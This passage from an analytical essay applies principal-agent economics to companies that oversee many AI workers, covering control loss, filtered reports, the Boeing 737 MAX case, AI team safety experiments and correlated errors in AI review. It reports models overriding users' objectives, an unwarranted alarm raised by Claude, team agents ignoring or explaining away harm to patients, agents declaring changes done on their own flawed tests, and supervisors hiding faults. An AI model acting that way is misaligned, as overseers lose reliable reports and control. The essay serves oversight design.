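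Vendors and the companies that deploy AI workers, by contrast, have money and reputations to lose, so the economics of delegation fits them quite well. A vendor that charges by the amount of text can quietly switch to a cheaper model, and customers may not notice. According to *Incentive-Responsive Agents*, Saig and colleagues have designed contracts that remove the incentive to do this. A customer can also switch vendors, so withdrawing a model works much better as a penalty for the vendor than as a penalty for the model.

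The law on who should pay when an AI agent does harm is still unsettled. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint et al., 2026) cites this case and says it remains an open question whether companies that deploy agents should be liable for harm even when they were not at fault. It also reports that California sued OpenAI in November 2026, alleging that the company endangered the public by developing and testing powerful models without adequate safeguards.

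Liability does not remove the need to detect harm. If only 1.5% of the harm was detected and courts awarded victims exactly what they had lost, a company would pay for 1.5% of the damage it did. To make it pay the full amount on average, courts would have to multiply each award by about 67. Companies also have the same reason as individual workers to concentrate on the faults that outsiders can measure.

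### Does the theory apply to AI?

The economist Robin Hanson thinks that principal-agent theory gives grounds for optimism. *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* responds to the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who had described a future in which AI systems pursue easily measured goals until people lose control of society. Agents can gain from knowing and doing things that their principals can't see, and economists call these gains "agency rents". Hanson finds it plausible that these rents grow roughly in proportion to the work. If AI agents do twice as much work, they may take and waste twice as much, but their principals also get twice the benefit.

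Greater ability doesn't obviously change this. Hanson points out that agents in economic models are usually assumed to reason perfectly, and still earn only modest rents. He imagines a twelve-year-old monarch choosing ministers to run the kingdom, and doubts that the child would be better off with stupid ones. Anyone who expects a catastrophe should therefore explain why AI differs so much from the cases economists have studied.

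In 2020, two researchers reviewed the principal-agent literature, consulted several economists and concluded that it offers little evidence either way. They found only two papers in which the principal was less rational than the agent. Most models also assume that the principal knows everything the agent could do, which rules out unpleasant surprises. Small changes in the assumptions can change the results, and most models assume that someone will enforce the contract. Agency rents also exclude what agents later do with their gains. If an employee spends an overpaid salary on a gun and shoots the employer, only the overpayment counts as an agency rent.

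Hanson replied that critics could make the same kind of complaint about any theory, and that the rents were not much larger in the existing models with less rational principals.

The reviewers worried about a gap in ability that doesn't exist with human-level AI workers, and they accepted that contracts might be enforceable when AI is about as intelligent as people. They also noted that AI is easy to copy, which increases competition between agents and could limit rents. Hanson is therefore probably right that the losses from ordinary slacking would be bearable.

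But Hanson also lists conditions that make delegation harder, including hidden actions and agents who can easily coordinate. Many actions are hidden in a company that reviews only 1.5% of its AI work, and identical copies could find it easier to coordinate. Supervisors' ignorance of what AI workers might do matters even at human level, because an ordinary employee with access to the company's accounts can do something nobody expected. Even if the average loss is modest, one such act could ruin the company.

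### Filling the gaps in instructions

Even workers who respond perfectly to incentives can only follow the contract they have, and no contract covers everything. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) compares the reward developers specify in training to an incomplete contract. Because developers can't spell out everything they want, they can't be sure what the resulting AI is trying to achieve.

Human contracts have gaps too, but law and custom fill many of them. A lawyer whose boss asks for shorter contracts knows not to delete the liability limit, even though the boss never mentioned it. In 2018, a computer scientist and a legal scholar used this comparison to propose that researchers build AI that can fill gaps as people do, by working out what the surrounding culture and law would imply.

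An AI worker could instead ask a supervisor, but frequent questions would use up the supervisors' time, just as a long list of approvals would. The less time supervisors have, the more the company depends on AI workers to understand what it would have wanted.

Human staff also follow professional norms. An accountant may refuse to falsify a figure even when nobody is likely to find out, partly from conscience and partly from fear of losing a licence. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model includes the ideal case, in which the worker shares the employer's objective and needs no incentive pay. If developers could train AI workers to share their employer's objective, most of the calculations about wages and penalties would be unnecessary.

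Training can give models values that override a user's wishes. In a 2023 experiment by Phelps and Ranson, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 acted as assistants in an online shopping task and overrode the objectives of the people they were serving. GPT-4 stuck to its trained values more rigidly than GPT-3.5 did. Both models are long out of date, and shopping is a mild test. The result is also a problem for employers, because a model that would refuse to commit fraud might, for the same reason, refuse a proper request.

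Some employees report wrongdoing by their colleagues or bosses. This protects an organisation partly because people differ. If 50 employees know about a fraud and each has an independent 5% chance of reporting it, there is a 92% chance that at least one will. Fifty copies of one model are not independent in this way. All 50 may stay silent if their training makes them treat that kind of fraud as normal, but nearly all may report it if they have learned to object, which would make them more reliable than the human employees.

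AI workers may also report problems that don't exist. When somebody told Claude that it was a computer program and could not put on a blazer and deliver goods, it tried to contact Anthropic's security team, though there was no emergency. If AI workers raised false alarms about 1% of the work, checking them would take two thirds of the example company's review time, as much as approvals for 1% of the work would.

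An employer can learn about a new accountant's honesty from references and years of acquaintance. A new model has neither, but a company can put a fraudulent instruction into a few hundred test jobs and count how many copies refuse it, report it or carry it out. The company would have to make the tests hard to distinguish from real work and repeat them whenever the vendor updated the model.

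## Adding layers of supervisors

When large organisations have more workers than one boss can watch, they have long appointed managers, and when there are too many managers to watch, they appoint other managers over them. A general gives orders to a few senior officers, each of whom commands a few more, and within six or seven steps the orders reach thousands of soldiers whom the general has never met. Ministries and companies work in much the same way.

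Each added layer of managers multiplies the number of workers that the people at the top can direct. If everyone manages ten subordinates, which is near the usual limit for people, one person can direct 10 workers without middle managers, 100 through one layer of them, and 10,000 through three. A hundred people could therefore direct a million AI workers through three layers. From the top down, those layers would contain 1,000, 10,000, and 100,000 managers, or 111,000 in all.

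If those middle managers were people, they could also review far more work than the hundred at the top. At the rates in the earlier example, one person can check the output of 1.5 AI workers running day and night. The 100 people at the top could check 0.015% of what a million workers produce, while the 100,000 lowest managers could check 15%. But the people at the top would see almost none of this work, so they would depend on managers to pass their instructions down accurately and report back honestly.

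### How much of an instruction survives

The economist Oliver Williamson modelled the losses along the way. Williamson (1967), in *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size*, used the letter α for the fraction of a superior's intentions that a subordinate actually carries out. If α is the same at every step, the fraction that survives k steps is:

surviving fraction = α^k

With four steps and an α of 0.9, this is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 66%. The remaining 34% is the control loss. At an α of 0.95, 81% would survive, and at 0.8 only 41% would.

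Suppose a company's leaders want it to pay small suppliers early when it has cash to spare. The first layer of managers tells subordinates to pay small suppliers early. The next layer of managers shortens this to "pay suppliers early". By the fourth step, AI workers are paying every supplier early and the company runs out of cash, even though everyone did roughly what the person above them had asked.

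Williamson supported the idea with experiments by the psychologist Frederic Bartlett, who had people pass stories and drawings along a chain. In one chain, 18 people each copied the previous person's drawing, and the picture gradually changed from an owl into a cat. People in such chains were often satisfied that they had passed on everything important.

Limited attention adds to the loss of control. *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability* (van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn, 2015) quotes Williamson's argument that a fully occupied top executive can learn about a new division only by giving up some detail about the old ones. Instructions to each division become less detailed for the same reason. Williamson expected some loss of control even when subordinates share their superiors' aims, and more when they don't. Training AI workers to want what their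 employer wants would therefore reduce the loss but not eliminate it.

Nobody has measured α for a whole company, so the 66% is an illustration, and α probably varies with the kind of instruction. In a survey of 215 departments, the practice of judging people by their output passed through three levels of management with relatively little loss, but close attention to how people worked showed almost no consistency between levels. A target of 500 contracts a day might therefore reach the bottom of the pyramid intact when an instruction to treat suppliers fairly does not.

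The formula also assumes that nobody repairs an error further down the chain. The economists Robin Marris and Dennis Mueller argued in 1980 that effective monitoring could keep errors from building up, which would let organisations grow without limit. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn reject this because a copy can never be more faithful than the original. But a copy can be more faithful than the one before it if somebody checks it against the original. An AI worker that can look up what the people at the top wrote about suppliers might notice that its manager left out the part about cash.

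### Fewer layers or closer supervision

The obvious way to reduce the loss is to give each manager more subordinates, which removes layers. The next table shows several ways for 100 people to direct a million workers. The last column gives the α each arrangement would need to preserve 66% of the intentions of those at the top.

| Subordinates per manager | Steps | Middle managers | α needed for 66% to survive |
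|---|---|---|---|
| About 5 | 6 | 274,000 | 93% |
| 10 | 4 | 111,000 | 90% |
| About 22 | 3 | 49,000 | 87% |
| 100 | 2 | 10,000 | 81% |
| 10,000 | 1 | None | 66% |

Moving from ten subordinates per manager to a hundred removes two steps and saves the pay of 101,000 managers. But each manager then has a tenth as much time for each subordinate. If this lowers α from 90% to less than 81%, the flatter company has less control than the taller one. The lowest managers could also check only 1.5% of the work, compared with 15% before. The better arrangement depends on how quickly supervision gets worse as the number of subordinates grows, which differs between jobs. A manager can probably oversee a hundred AI workers that match invoices more easily than a hundred that negotiate contracts.

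Williamson used control loss to explain why companies stop growing. In his model, a fraction α of a subordinate's work serves the superior's objectives at each level of the hierarchy, and the rest is wasted. Suppose each worker costs $100 a day, including a share of the managers' pay, and would produce $150 of value if nothing were lost. If each manager has ten subordinates and α is 0.9, a company with three levels below the top has 1,000 workers who each produce $109, and it makes a profit of about $9,350 a day. With a fourth level, it would have 10,000 workers, but each would produce only $98, and the company would lose money.

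AI workers could make this limit much weaker. After six steps, one person directs a million workers and 53% of that person's intentions survive. If each worker cost $10 a day instead of $100, the company would still make nearly $70 a day from each one at that point. A company run only for profit would keep adding layers long after the people at the top had lost track of what it was doing.

The model also underestimates the cost of lost work by treating it as merely wasted. An AI worker that misunderstands an instruction could delete records or sign bad contracts, which would cost far more than its $10.

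### What happens to reports on the way up

Reports have to travel up through the same layers and get shorter on the way. Suppose each of the million AI workers wrote one 15-word sentence a day about its work. Each person at the top would receive 10,000 sentences. Reading them at 250 words a minute would take ten hours, so someone lower down has to decide what to leave out.

Gordon Tullock, an economist and former diplomat, examined those decisions in *The Politics of Bureaucracy* (1965). An official who wants a promotion needs a superior's good opinion, and so has a reason to report what the superior would like to hear. The superior, who also wants a promotion, then selects what to pass on from those reports. If three layers of managers each leave out half of the bad news they receive, only an eighth of it reaches the top, even if no manager lies.

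*Inside Bureaucracy* (1967), by the economist Anthony Downs, describes ways for leaders to guard against distorted reports. They can give two departments overlapping duties and compare their reports, get information from outsiders, or go around the managers and ask workers directly. They can also discount what they hear. A minister who knows that generals always ask for twice the troops they need can halve the request. Discounting works only if the minister knows which way a report is biased, and it fails if the general never mentioned a problem.

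Downs also thought that control at the top weakens as an organisation grows, and that attempts to restore it tend to create another organisation. Leaders who distrust their managers' reports might set up an inspectorate, which then requires managers to send it reports too. Managers learn what satisfies the inspectors and spend time producing it, and the inspectors respond by asking for more detail. Before long, the inspectorate has its own layers of management, and the leaders have to check whether it is doing its job.

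AI would make inspectors cheap to hire, but people would still have to read the inspectors' reports. Suppose a company has 100 people overseeing a million AI workers, and it adds one AI inspector for every ten workers. If each inspector wrote a page a day, each person would receive 1,000 pages a day.

Some of this theory fits AI workers poorly. They have no promotion to seek, and an AI manager's summary can link to complete logs, so a person who doubts the summary can check them. But training could create a similar bias. If developers reward AI managers for reports that people rate highly, and people prefer good news, the managers may learn to leave out bad news.

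van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn go further than Downs. They argue that control loss grows over time as well as with size, until the people at the top lack the information they need even to work out what is wrong. At that point they can no longer repair it. The support for this comes from a simulation that builds in the gradual decay of communication, so it shows how such a collapse could happen, not that every organisation is heading for one.

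### When control loss limits size

Whether a tall hierarchy must lose control also depends on how managers monitor employees. Calvo and Wellisz (1978) found that control loss can limit a company's size if employees know when someone is monitoring them, but that the number of layers places no limit on size if they can't tell.

Suppose a workshop's staff work only while the foreman is there, and the foreman is scheduled to be there for 90% of the day. The company gets 90% of a day's work. If the foreman also skips the 10% of scheduled time when the owner is sure not to notice, the company gets 81%. The losses multiply with each layer, as in Williamson's formula. If checks come as a surprise, slacking is always risky, and high enough pay can keep both the foreman and the staff working all day. Adding another manager above the foreman then doesn't reduce anyone's effort. The same analysis gives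 companies a reason to pay people at higher levels more than equally able people below them.

van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn dismiss this result as dependent on "brave additional assumptions" and cite a 1981 paper as a mathematical refutation. Part of the disagreement may come from the two sides describing different losses. Surprise checks can stop a manager from slacking, but they can't stop a hard-working manager from misunderstanding an instruction.

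Yingyi Qian combined the two approaches in *Incentives and Loss of Control in an Optimal Hierarchy* (1994). In Qian's model, people choose how hard to work based on their pay and their chance of being checked, and poor work by a manager makes everyone below that manager less productive. The losses therefore again multiply with each added layer. The organisation can reduce these losses by choosing pay, the number of layers and the number of subordinates per manager together. In such a model, it is worth spending the most on good work near the top, where one careless manager affects the most people.

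A company with AI workers is in the better of Calvo and Wellisz's two situations if it chooses which work to review after the workers have finished, and in the worse one if the workers can recognise the kinds of work that people never review.

### How the US aviation regulator delegated its work to Boeing

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve every new American aircraft design. For more than 50 years, it has let manufacturers' employees do some of this work, because they know the aircraft well and the FAA has limited staff. Under a programme that began in 2005, Boeing chose and managed the employees who acted for the FAA. Boeing paid these authorised representatives, but they were supposed to judge its aircraft as the regulator would.

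Congress investigated the arrangement after two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. In both crashes, software called MCAS had repeatedly pushed the nose down in response to readings from a faulty sensor. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), the FAA office that oversaw Boeing had 45 staff for about 1,500 authorised representatives. Only 24 of the staff were engineers, and six of those were senior.

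That is 33 representatives for each member of staff, or 63 for each engineer. The example company has a worse ratio, with 100 AI workers per supervisor. But the FAA office was responsible for all of Boeing's airliners, with about two technical staff for each programme, and its engineers also did certification work. The FAA delegated more of the work to Boeing as the project went on, from 28 of 87 certification tasks in 2013 to 79 of 91 by November 2016, four months before it approved the aircraft.

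The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found that important information about MCAS stayed inside Boeing or reached only part of the FAA:

- In 2013, Boeing employees planned to describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to an existing system, because emphasising that it was new might lead to more certification work and pilot training. An authorised representative agreed to the plan.
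- In March 2016, Boeing redesigned MCAS to give it more power over the aircraft. FAA staff responsible for overseeing Boeing and for pilot training did not learn of the redesign until after the first crash.
- Later in 2016, a representative questioned whether MCAS could activate repeatedly, after a test pilot had trouble with it. Boeing decided that this broke no real requirement and made minor adjustments. Nobody told the FAA about the concern.
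- Several representatives knew that a Boeing test pilot had needed more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS in a simulator, and had found the result "catastrophic". They did not tell the FAA, because no rule specifically required it.

The first and third cases resemble the filtering that Tullock described. In both, some people close to the work noticed a problem, but their colleagues explained it away before anyone who could stop the project heard about it.

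An extra layer made this more likely. Representatives had previously dealt with a contact at the FAA. The new programme put Boeing managers and advisers between them, partly to reduce the number of questions that reached the FAA's experts. An international panel of aviation authorities found that this arrangement prevented representatives from freely raising concerns. It also found that information about MCAS had reached the FAA in fragments, through groups that were not in contact with each other. The panel believed that if the FAA's technical staff had known the details, they would probably have discovered that the system could overpower the pilots' other controls.

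The Department of Transportation's internal watchdog, the Office of Inspector General, reached similar conclusions in 2021. It found that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash, and that the delegation programme did not ensure that Boeing's representatives were independent enough.

Democratic staff wrote the House report, and Boeing disputes parts of it. The company says it repeatedly told the FAA about MCAS by name and described it as new. The committee accepts that Boeing sometimes did so, but objects to how the company presented the system and what it left out.

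A shortage of FAA staff was also only part of the problem. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the representatives who responded perceived potential "undue pressure", and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. The committee found that senior FAA managers had sometimes overruled their own experts in ways that helped Boeing's business, which hiring more engineers would not have solved.

The 737 MAX case does not show that delegation always fails. American airlines had only one passenger death between 2010 and 2018, while manufacturers were doing much of the certification work. The FAA had intended to delegate the certification of familiar, low-risk designs so that its experts could concentrate on new and critical ones, but with the 737 MAX it also delegated much of the work on a new and critical system.

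### Replacing middle managers with AI

Hiring 111,000 people to manage a million AI workers would use up much of the money saved by using them, so companies will want AI to do the managing too. In *What fully automated firms will look like* (January 2025), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued that this would also remove most of the control loss, and he expects "approximately no miscommunication, ever again". In his example, copies of one AI executive replace all of Google's 30,000 middle managers, and a central AI takes in what every copy learned from customers, engineers and negotiations. It could do this by reading summaries, by exchanging the models' internal representations directly, or by having its own weights modified.

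In Williamson's formula, this would bring α close to one. At an α of 0.99, 96% of the top's intentions would survive four steps, and at 0.999, 99.6% would. A company can already do part of this by showing every AI worker the exact words of the people at the top, so that no manager has to paraphrase them. This would prevent the kind of error that turned Bartlett's owl into a cat, though workers might still interpret the words differently.

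Perfect communication among the copies would help the people above them less, because those people would read no faster. The AI managers would still have to reduce the work of 10,000 AI workers to something one person can read in a day. Exchanging internal representations could even make oversight harder. A supervisor can read a written message between two AI managers and see what one asked the other to do, but would struggle to make sense of a long list of numbers. Patel notes that keeping some messages in words or similar units also has the advantage of forcing a model to compress what it knows into a useful insight.

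The available evidence suggests that AI workers in a team often don't check whether the whole product is safe. Copies might also omit the same things from their reports because they share blind spots, but the evidence points to the first, simpler problem.

### What AI agents neglect when they work in teams

*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams on 12 tasks and found that the teams behaved less ethically. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) investigated why, and how to prevent it, using five of Anthropic's Claude models. In the coding tasks, each team had one AI project manager and eight AI coders, all running on the same model. The manager divided the job into eight parts and gave one to each coder. The agents could not see each other's reasoning or conversations,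 so the teams were much more like a human office than like Patel's merged copies.

In one task, agents wrote a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They were told to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. Treatment cost $4,000, so they could not do both. The researchers measured safety by the share of sepsis cases that the program caught. A program that missed more cases also saved more money, so a low score did not mean that the agents were poor programmers.

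With the most capable model, Mythos Preview, the team's program caught 59 percentage points fewer cases than a single agent's program. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, but only 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. In a second task, where agents built a system to recommend popular news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview instead had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. A company therefore could not have learned how much worse the team would be by testing a model on its own, or even in a team on a different task.

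To look for a cause, the researchers had another AI model read the transcripts of each run and record whether any agent had tested the complete program on real data, noticed that it harmed patients, and tried to fix it. Teams did all three less often than single agents. Across the five models, an agent noticed the harm in only 27% of the sepsis runs by ordinary teams. Agents in teams that noticed the problem were more likely than a single agent to ignore it, explain it away or leave it to another agent. Srinivasan and colleagues call this diffusion of responsibility, after the finding in psychology that people are less likely to help in an emergency when others are present.

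These three behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the difference between teams and single agents in the sepsis task. In the news task they accounted for only 16%, which could have been due to chance, so something else must cause most of the difference there. The researchers observed these behaviours but did not control them, so the 84% is weaker evidence of causation than the comparison between teams and single agents.

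People often want an AI worker to stay within its assigned task, because a coder that rewrote its colleagues' files whenever it disagreed with them would cause other problems. But when all eight coders keep to their own parts, nobody may be looking after the project as a whole.

Srinivasan and colleagues then tried different ways of organising the teams. The table shows how many percentage points each arrangement added to the ordinary team's safety score, averaged over the five models.

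| Arrangement | Sepsis | News |
|---|---|---|
| Group chat | 12.5 (unclear) | 4.3 |
| Safety lead | 26.4 | 1.5 (unclear) |
| Safety document | 15.2 | 5.3 |
| Safety lead and safety document | 31.8 | 8.5 |
| A single agent instead of a team | 24.1 | 12.4 |

"Unclear" marks gains so small or variable that they could be due to chance. The manager made one of the eight coders the safety lead, who was responsible for the safety of the complete program and could change any file. The manager also wrote the safety document, which stated what the whole system had to achieve, before dividing up the work. The document seems to have made agents more cautious in their own parts of the program, which may be why it worked well alongside a safety lead. It did not lead them to test more or notice more harm.

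Several arrangements that a manager might try first did not reliably close the gap. Reviews by a dedicated reviewer, other coders or the manager were not enough, even when the researchers told reviewers to look for safety problems in the whole system. Telling every coder that it was personally responsible for safety did not reliably work either, nor did telling coders to refer safety concerns to the manager. That last arrangement, which resembles the one at Boeing where concerns had to pass through managers, can help only if somebody notices a problem.

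The researchers also had teams write consulting proposals, some of them for ethically dubious clients, and an AI model scored the proposals for ethics. With Opus 4.1, adding an ethics lead who had authority over the team but stood outside the normal chain of command raised the team's score above that of a single agent. With most of the other models, teams had trailed single agents by less to begin with.

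All of these results come from one company's models, and the coding teams had a single layer of management. Nobody has shown that a safety lead would work as well at the bottom of a four-step pyramid, where no single agent could test everything the company makes. The company would need safety leads at several levels, including some responsible for harms that arise between teams, such as the contracts that together promise more steel than the company can buy.

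The leads would also need a way to reach people. If a million AI workers formed teams of ten, there would be 100,000 safety leads. If each concern took a person five minutes, the 100 people at the top could handle 7,200 a day by spending six hours on nothing else, so each lead could raise one about every two weeks. A company that used more AI managers to filter the concerns would recreate the buffer between Boeing's representatives and the FAA. It could reduce that danger by letting any lead contact a person directly about a short list of serious matters, and by having people read a random sample of the concerns that the AI managers had not passed on.

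## Using AI to check AI work

The most common answer to a shortage of human reviewers is to have AI do the reviewing too. A company that can rent 10,000 AI workers can also rent 10,000 AI reviewers and, at least nominally, have all the work reviewed. How much this helps depends on how many faults the AI reviewers miss and whether they tend to miss the same ones.

### How an automated review system works

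In March 2026 Anthropic released Code Review, the system it uses on nearly all of its own pull requests. When a developer opens a pull request, several AI agents read the change at the same time and look for bugs. Agents then try to confirm each suspected bug, discard false alarms and rank the rest by severity. The developer receives one summary comment, plus notes on the lines with problems. Large changes get more agents and a closer reading. The system cannot approve changes, so a person still makes that decision.

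The AI reviewer finds problems in 84% of pull requests with more than 1,000 changed lines, averaging 7.5 per pull request, and in 31% of those with fewer than 50, averaging 0.5. It flagged one single-line change that looked routine but would have stopped users from logging in to a service. The engineer said afterwards that they would not have noticed the problem. Findings like this explain why the share of pull requests with substantive comments rose from 16% to 54%.

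An average AI review takes about 20 minutes and costs $15 to $25. The supervisors in the earlier example also need 20 minutes for an average piece of work, so the AI costs about as much as a person paid $45 to $75 an hour. But the company wouldn't have to hire the 6,667 supervisors it would need to check all 120,000 pieces of work a day. It could buy that many AI reviews for about $2.4 million a day and start them all at once.

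Anthropic's engineers mark fewer than 1% of the findings as incorrect. This suggests that the system raises few false alarms, but it doesn't show how many bugs the system misses. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 54% of developers said that AI comments missed some important issues at least half the time. Most of them still liked AI review, and 78% said it had improved the quality of their own reviewing. But those who used it found it slightly harder to keep up with the volume of pull requests than those who didn't, perhaps because the busiest people are the most likely to try it.

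### Which bugs it would have caught

Anthropic has also tried automated review on old code. Its *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports that an AI reading every change in advance would have found about a third of "the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai", the company's chat website.

The analysis covered only bugs that got past the checks of the time and then caused an incident on one website. It left out bugs that engineers had caught before release and bugs that nobody has noticed yet, so the one-third figure does not apply to all bugs. People had already missed every bug in the analysis, so catching a third of them is a real gain over what the company had before, though the other two thirds would still have caused their incidents.

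Anthropic attributes the faulty code to its engineers, whom it ranks among the world's best at building such systems. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code the company merged, so a Claude reviewer now mostly reads Claude's work. It may be worse at spotting Claude's mistakes than at spotting engineers' mistakes.

### Why a second reviewer may add little

Suppose two reviewers each miss 20% of faults. If their misses have nothing to do with each other, both miss a given fault 20% of 20% of the time, which is 4%. If they find the same things difficult, they miss the same faults more often. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a standard formula for this. With miss rates m₁ and m₂ and a correlation of ρ between the misses:

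share both miss = m₁ × m₂ + ρ × √(m₁ × (1 − m₁) × m₂ × (1 − m₂))

For two reviewers who each miss 20%, the square root is 0.16. A correlation of 0.5 therefore adds 8 percentage points to the original 4%, so both reviewers miss 12%. The table applies the formula to the example company, assuming that 5% of its daily work, or 6,000 pieces, is faulty.

| Correlation | Faults both reviewers miss | Faulty pieces that get through each day | Share of one reviewer's misses that the other catches |
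|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 240 | 80% |
| 0.25 | 8% | 480 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 720 | 40% |
| 0.75 | 16% | 960 | 20% |
| 1 | 20% | 1,200 | 0% |

One reviewer working alone would let through 1,200. At a correlation of 0.5, the second reviewer still stops 480 of those, which may well justify adding it. But a manager who assumed independence would expect it to stop 960.

Adding more reviewers runs into a limit. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, uses a formula from survey statistics to work out how many independent votes a panel of k judges is worth when their errors have an average correlation of ρ:

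independent votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × ρ)

Kohli had nine models from seven developers judge whether one sentence followed from another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. At that correlation, even a thousand models would be equivalent to fewer than 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas nine independent judges would be expected to all be wrong on fewer than one. When all nine models agreed, they were right 91% of the time, whereas nine independent judges who agreed would almost certainly be right.

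### How often different models make the same mistakes

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) also found that models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen at random. Errors were more alike among models from the same company. They were also more alike among more accurate models, even from different companies, which suggests that the problem may grow as models improve.

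The models' errors overlapped even more on questions about Colombian law. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that failed a question picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time. Fifteen models voting together got 84.3% of the questions right, while the best of them got 90.5% alone. At least one model had the right answer to 98.4% of the questions, but a vote can't show which model is right.

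The correlation between pairs of models can also understate how often a whole group fails together. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 67 models the same 330 mathematics problems, and all 67 failed on 17 of them (5.2%). The pairwise correlations predicted about 2.3%. Because the 5.2% is based on so few problems, the true gap could be a good deal smaller or larger.

People's errors are correlated too, though apparently less than models' errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three models forecasting real events, and cites a usual range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. By Kohli's measure, human annotators were equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes, about twice as many as the models.

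Some of this overlap may come from the tests. If the official answer to a question is wrong, every model that knows the subject will be marked wrong for the same answer. Most of these studies also had models answer questions, which is a different task from reviewing someone else's work. A model might get a question wrong and still notice that another model's answer is badly argued.

### Choosing a reviewer

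Using a reviewer from another developer can make errors less correlated without much reducing the share that both reviewers miss. Gorbett and colleagues tested this with 15 models that judged whether statements were true, reading the verdicts from the models' internal activity. In one version of the test, pairing models from different families cut the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false statements that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and in another version it rose slightly. Each model's own error rate mattered at least as much as the correlation. Similarly, in the table's example, halving the correlation from 0.5 to 0.25 reduces joint misses from 12% to 8%, while halving both reviewers' miss rates reduces them to 5.5%.

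Experiments with code also favour ability. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's Codex, using GPT-5.5, wrote programs for 116 competition problems and then reviewed the programs without running them. The reviewer could rewrite anything it judged to be wrong.

| Writer | Correct without review | After review by Claude | After review by Codex |
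|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |
| Codex | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |

When Claude reviewed its own programs, it repaired three and broke three, for no net gain. Codex's programs improved a lot even when Codex reviewed them itself. But when Codex reviewed Claude's programs, it repaired three and broke 13, so using a different reviewer did harm when that reviewer was the weaker programmer. A system that only comments, like Code Review, avoids some of this harm if somebody rejects the bad suggestions.

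For *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in programs and documents that Claude had written. Song discarded one set of sessions because nobody could confirm where its records came from. Two separate reviews by Claude found 42.7% of the errors, while one review each by Claude and another model found 56.7%. But two reviews by the best of the other models found about as many as the mixed pair, so the improvement may simply have come from using a better reviewer. A company choosing a reviewer should therefore measure how many faults each candidate finds in the company's own work, and treat having a different developer as a secondary advantage.

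How well a model reviews its own work depends heavily on what it is asked. *Broken by Default* (2026) asked models to look for security holes in 89 pieces of their own code, all of which had proven holes. The models recognised 79%, but a model that called everything unsafe would have scored 100%.

*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) tested models on a broader question, whether a finished change to a program was correct, and the models were right only 53% of the time. Looking for one known kind of fault is a much narrower job than judging whether the work does everything it should.

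Cuadron and Gupta also had agents make 20 changes in a row to the same program, each building on the last. On average, agents finished 51% of these sequences with everything working. Agents declared each change done when their own tests passed, even if those tests had missed a mistake, and the change after a mistake failed about twice as often. When agents learned that a change had failed hidden tests and got one chance to repair it, they finished 59%. The hidden tests were based on ones that the projects' human developers had written, and they helped because they drew on knowledge the agents lacked about what the program should do.

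### False confidence

An AI reviewer that misses some faults still catches others, so adding one to the existing human review should do no harm. The danger is that a company will count AI reviews as equal to human ones and let people review less, as happened at the company that He and colleagues studied. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) argues that using AI to verify AI creates false confidence in this way. Cheap AI checks make more work look verified, but if the checker and the worker fail in the same ways, the company's records can look steady or improve while more of the work departs from what people wanted.

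Suppose the example company replaces human review of 1.5% of its work with AI review of all of it, and the AI reviewers catch 80% of ordinary faults. The company now catches far more of those faults. But suppose neither the AI workers nor the AI reviewers know about the unusual rule on late payment. The reviewers then pass every contract that breaks it, and the records show that two AI systems looked at each contract and found nothing wrong, so a supervisor who would once have been suspicious of an unchecked contract now has a reason not to open these.

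Catalini and colleagues reach this conclusion from an economic model, assuming that errors are correlated. The measurements of correlation support that assumption, but nobody has measured how much human attention AI review displaces across the economy, or how much damage follows.

### A reviewer who wants the work to pass

The reviewers discussed so far have been trying to find faults. Economists have long studied supervisors who find a fault and keep quiet about it. In *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1986), Jean Tirole modelled an owner who employs a worker and pays a supervisor to watch the worker. When output is low, the owner can't tell whether the worker was lazy or the job was hard. The supervisor sometimes obtains proof that the job was easy, which the supervisor can hide but can't forge. The worker can offer the supervisor something in return for hiding it.

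If proof that the job was easy would cost the worker $1,000, the worker will offer the supervisor up to $1,000 to hide it. The owner therefore has to pay the supervisor at least that much to hand it over, unless side deals between the worker and supervisor are difficult to arrange. This makes honest supervision expensive, so the owner may rely on it less. Without such a reward, the supervisor acts somewhat like the worker's advocate, passing on evidence that the job was hard and hiding evidence that it was easy.

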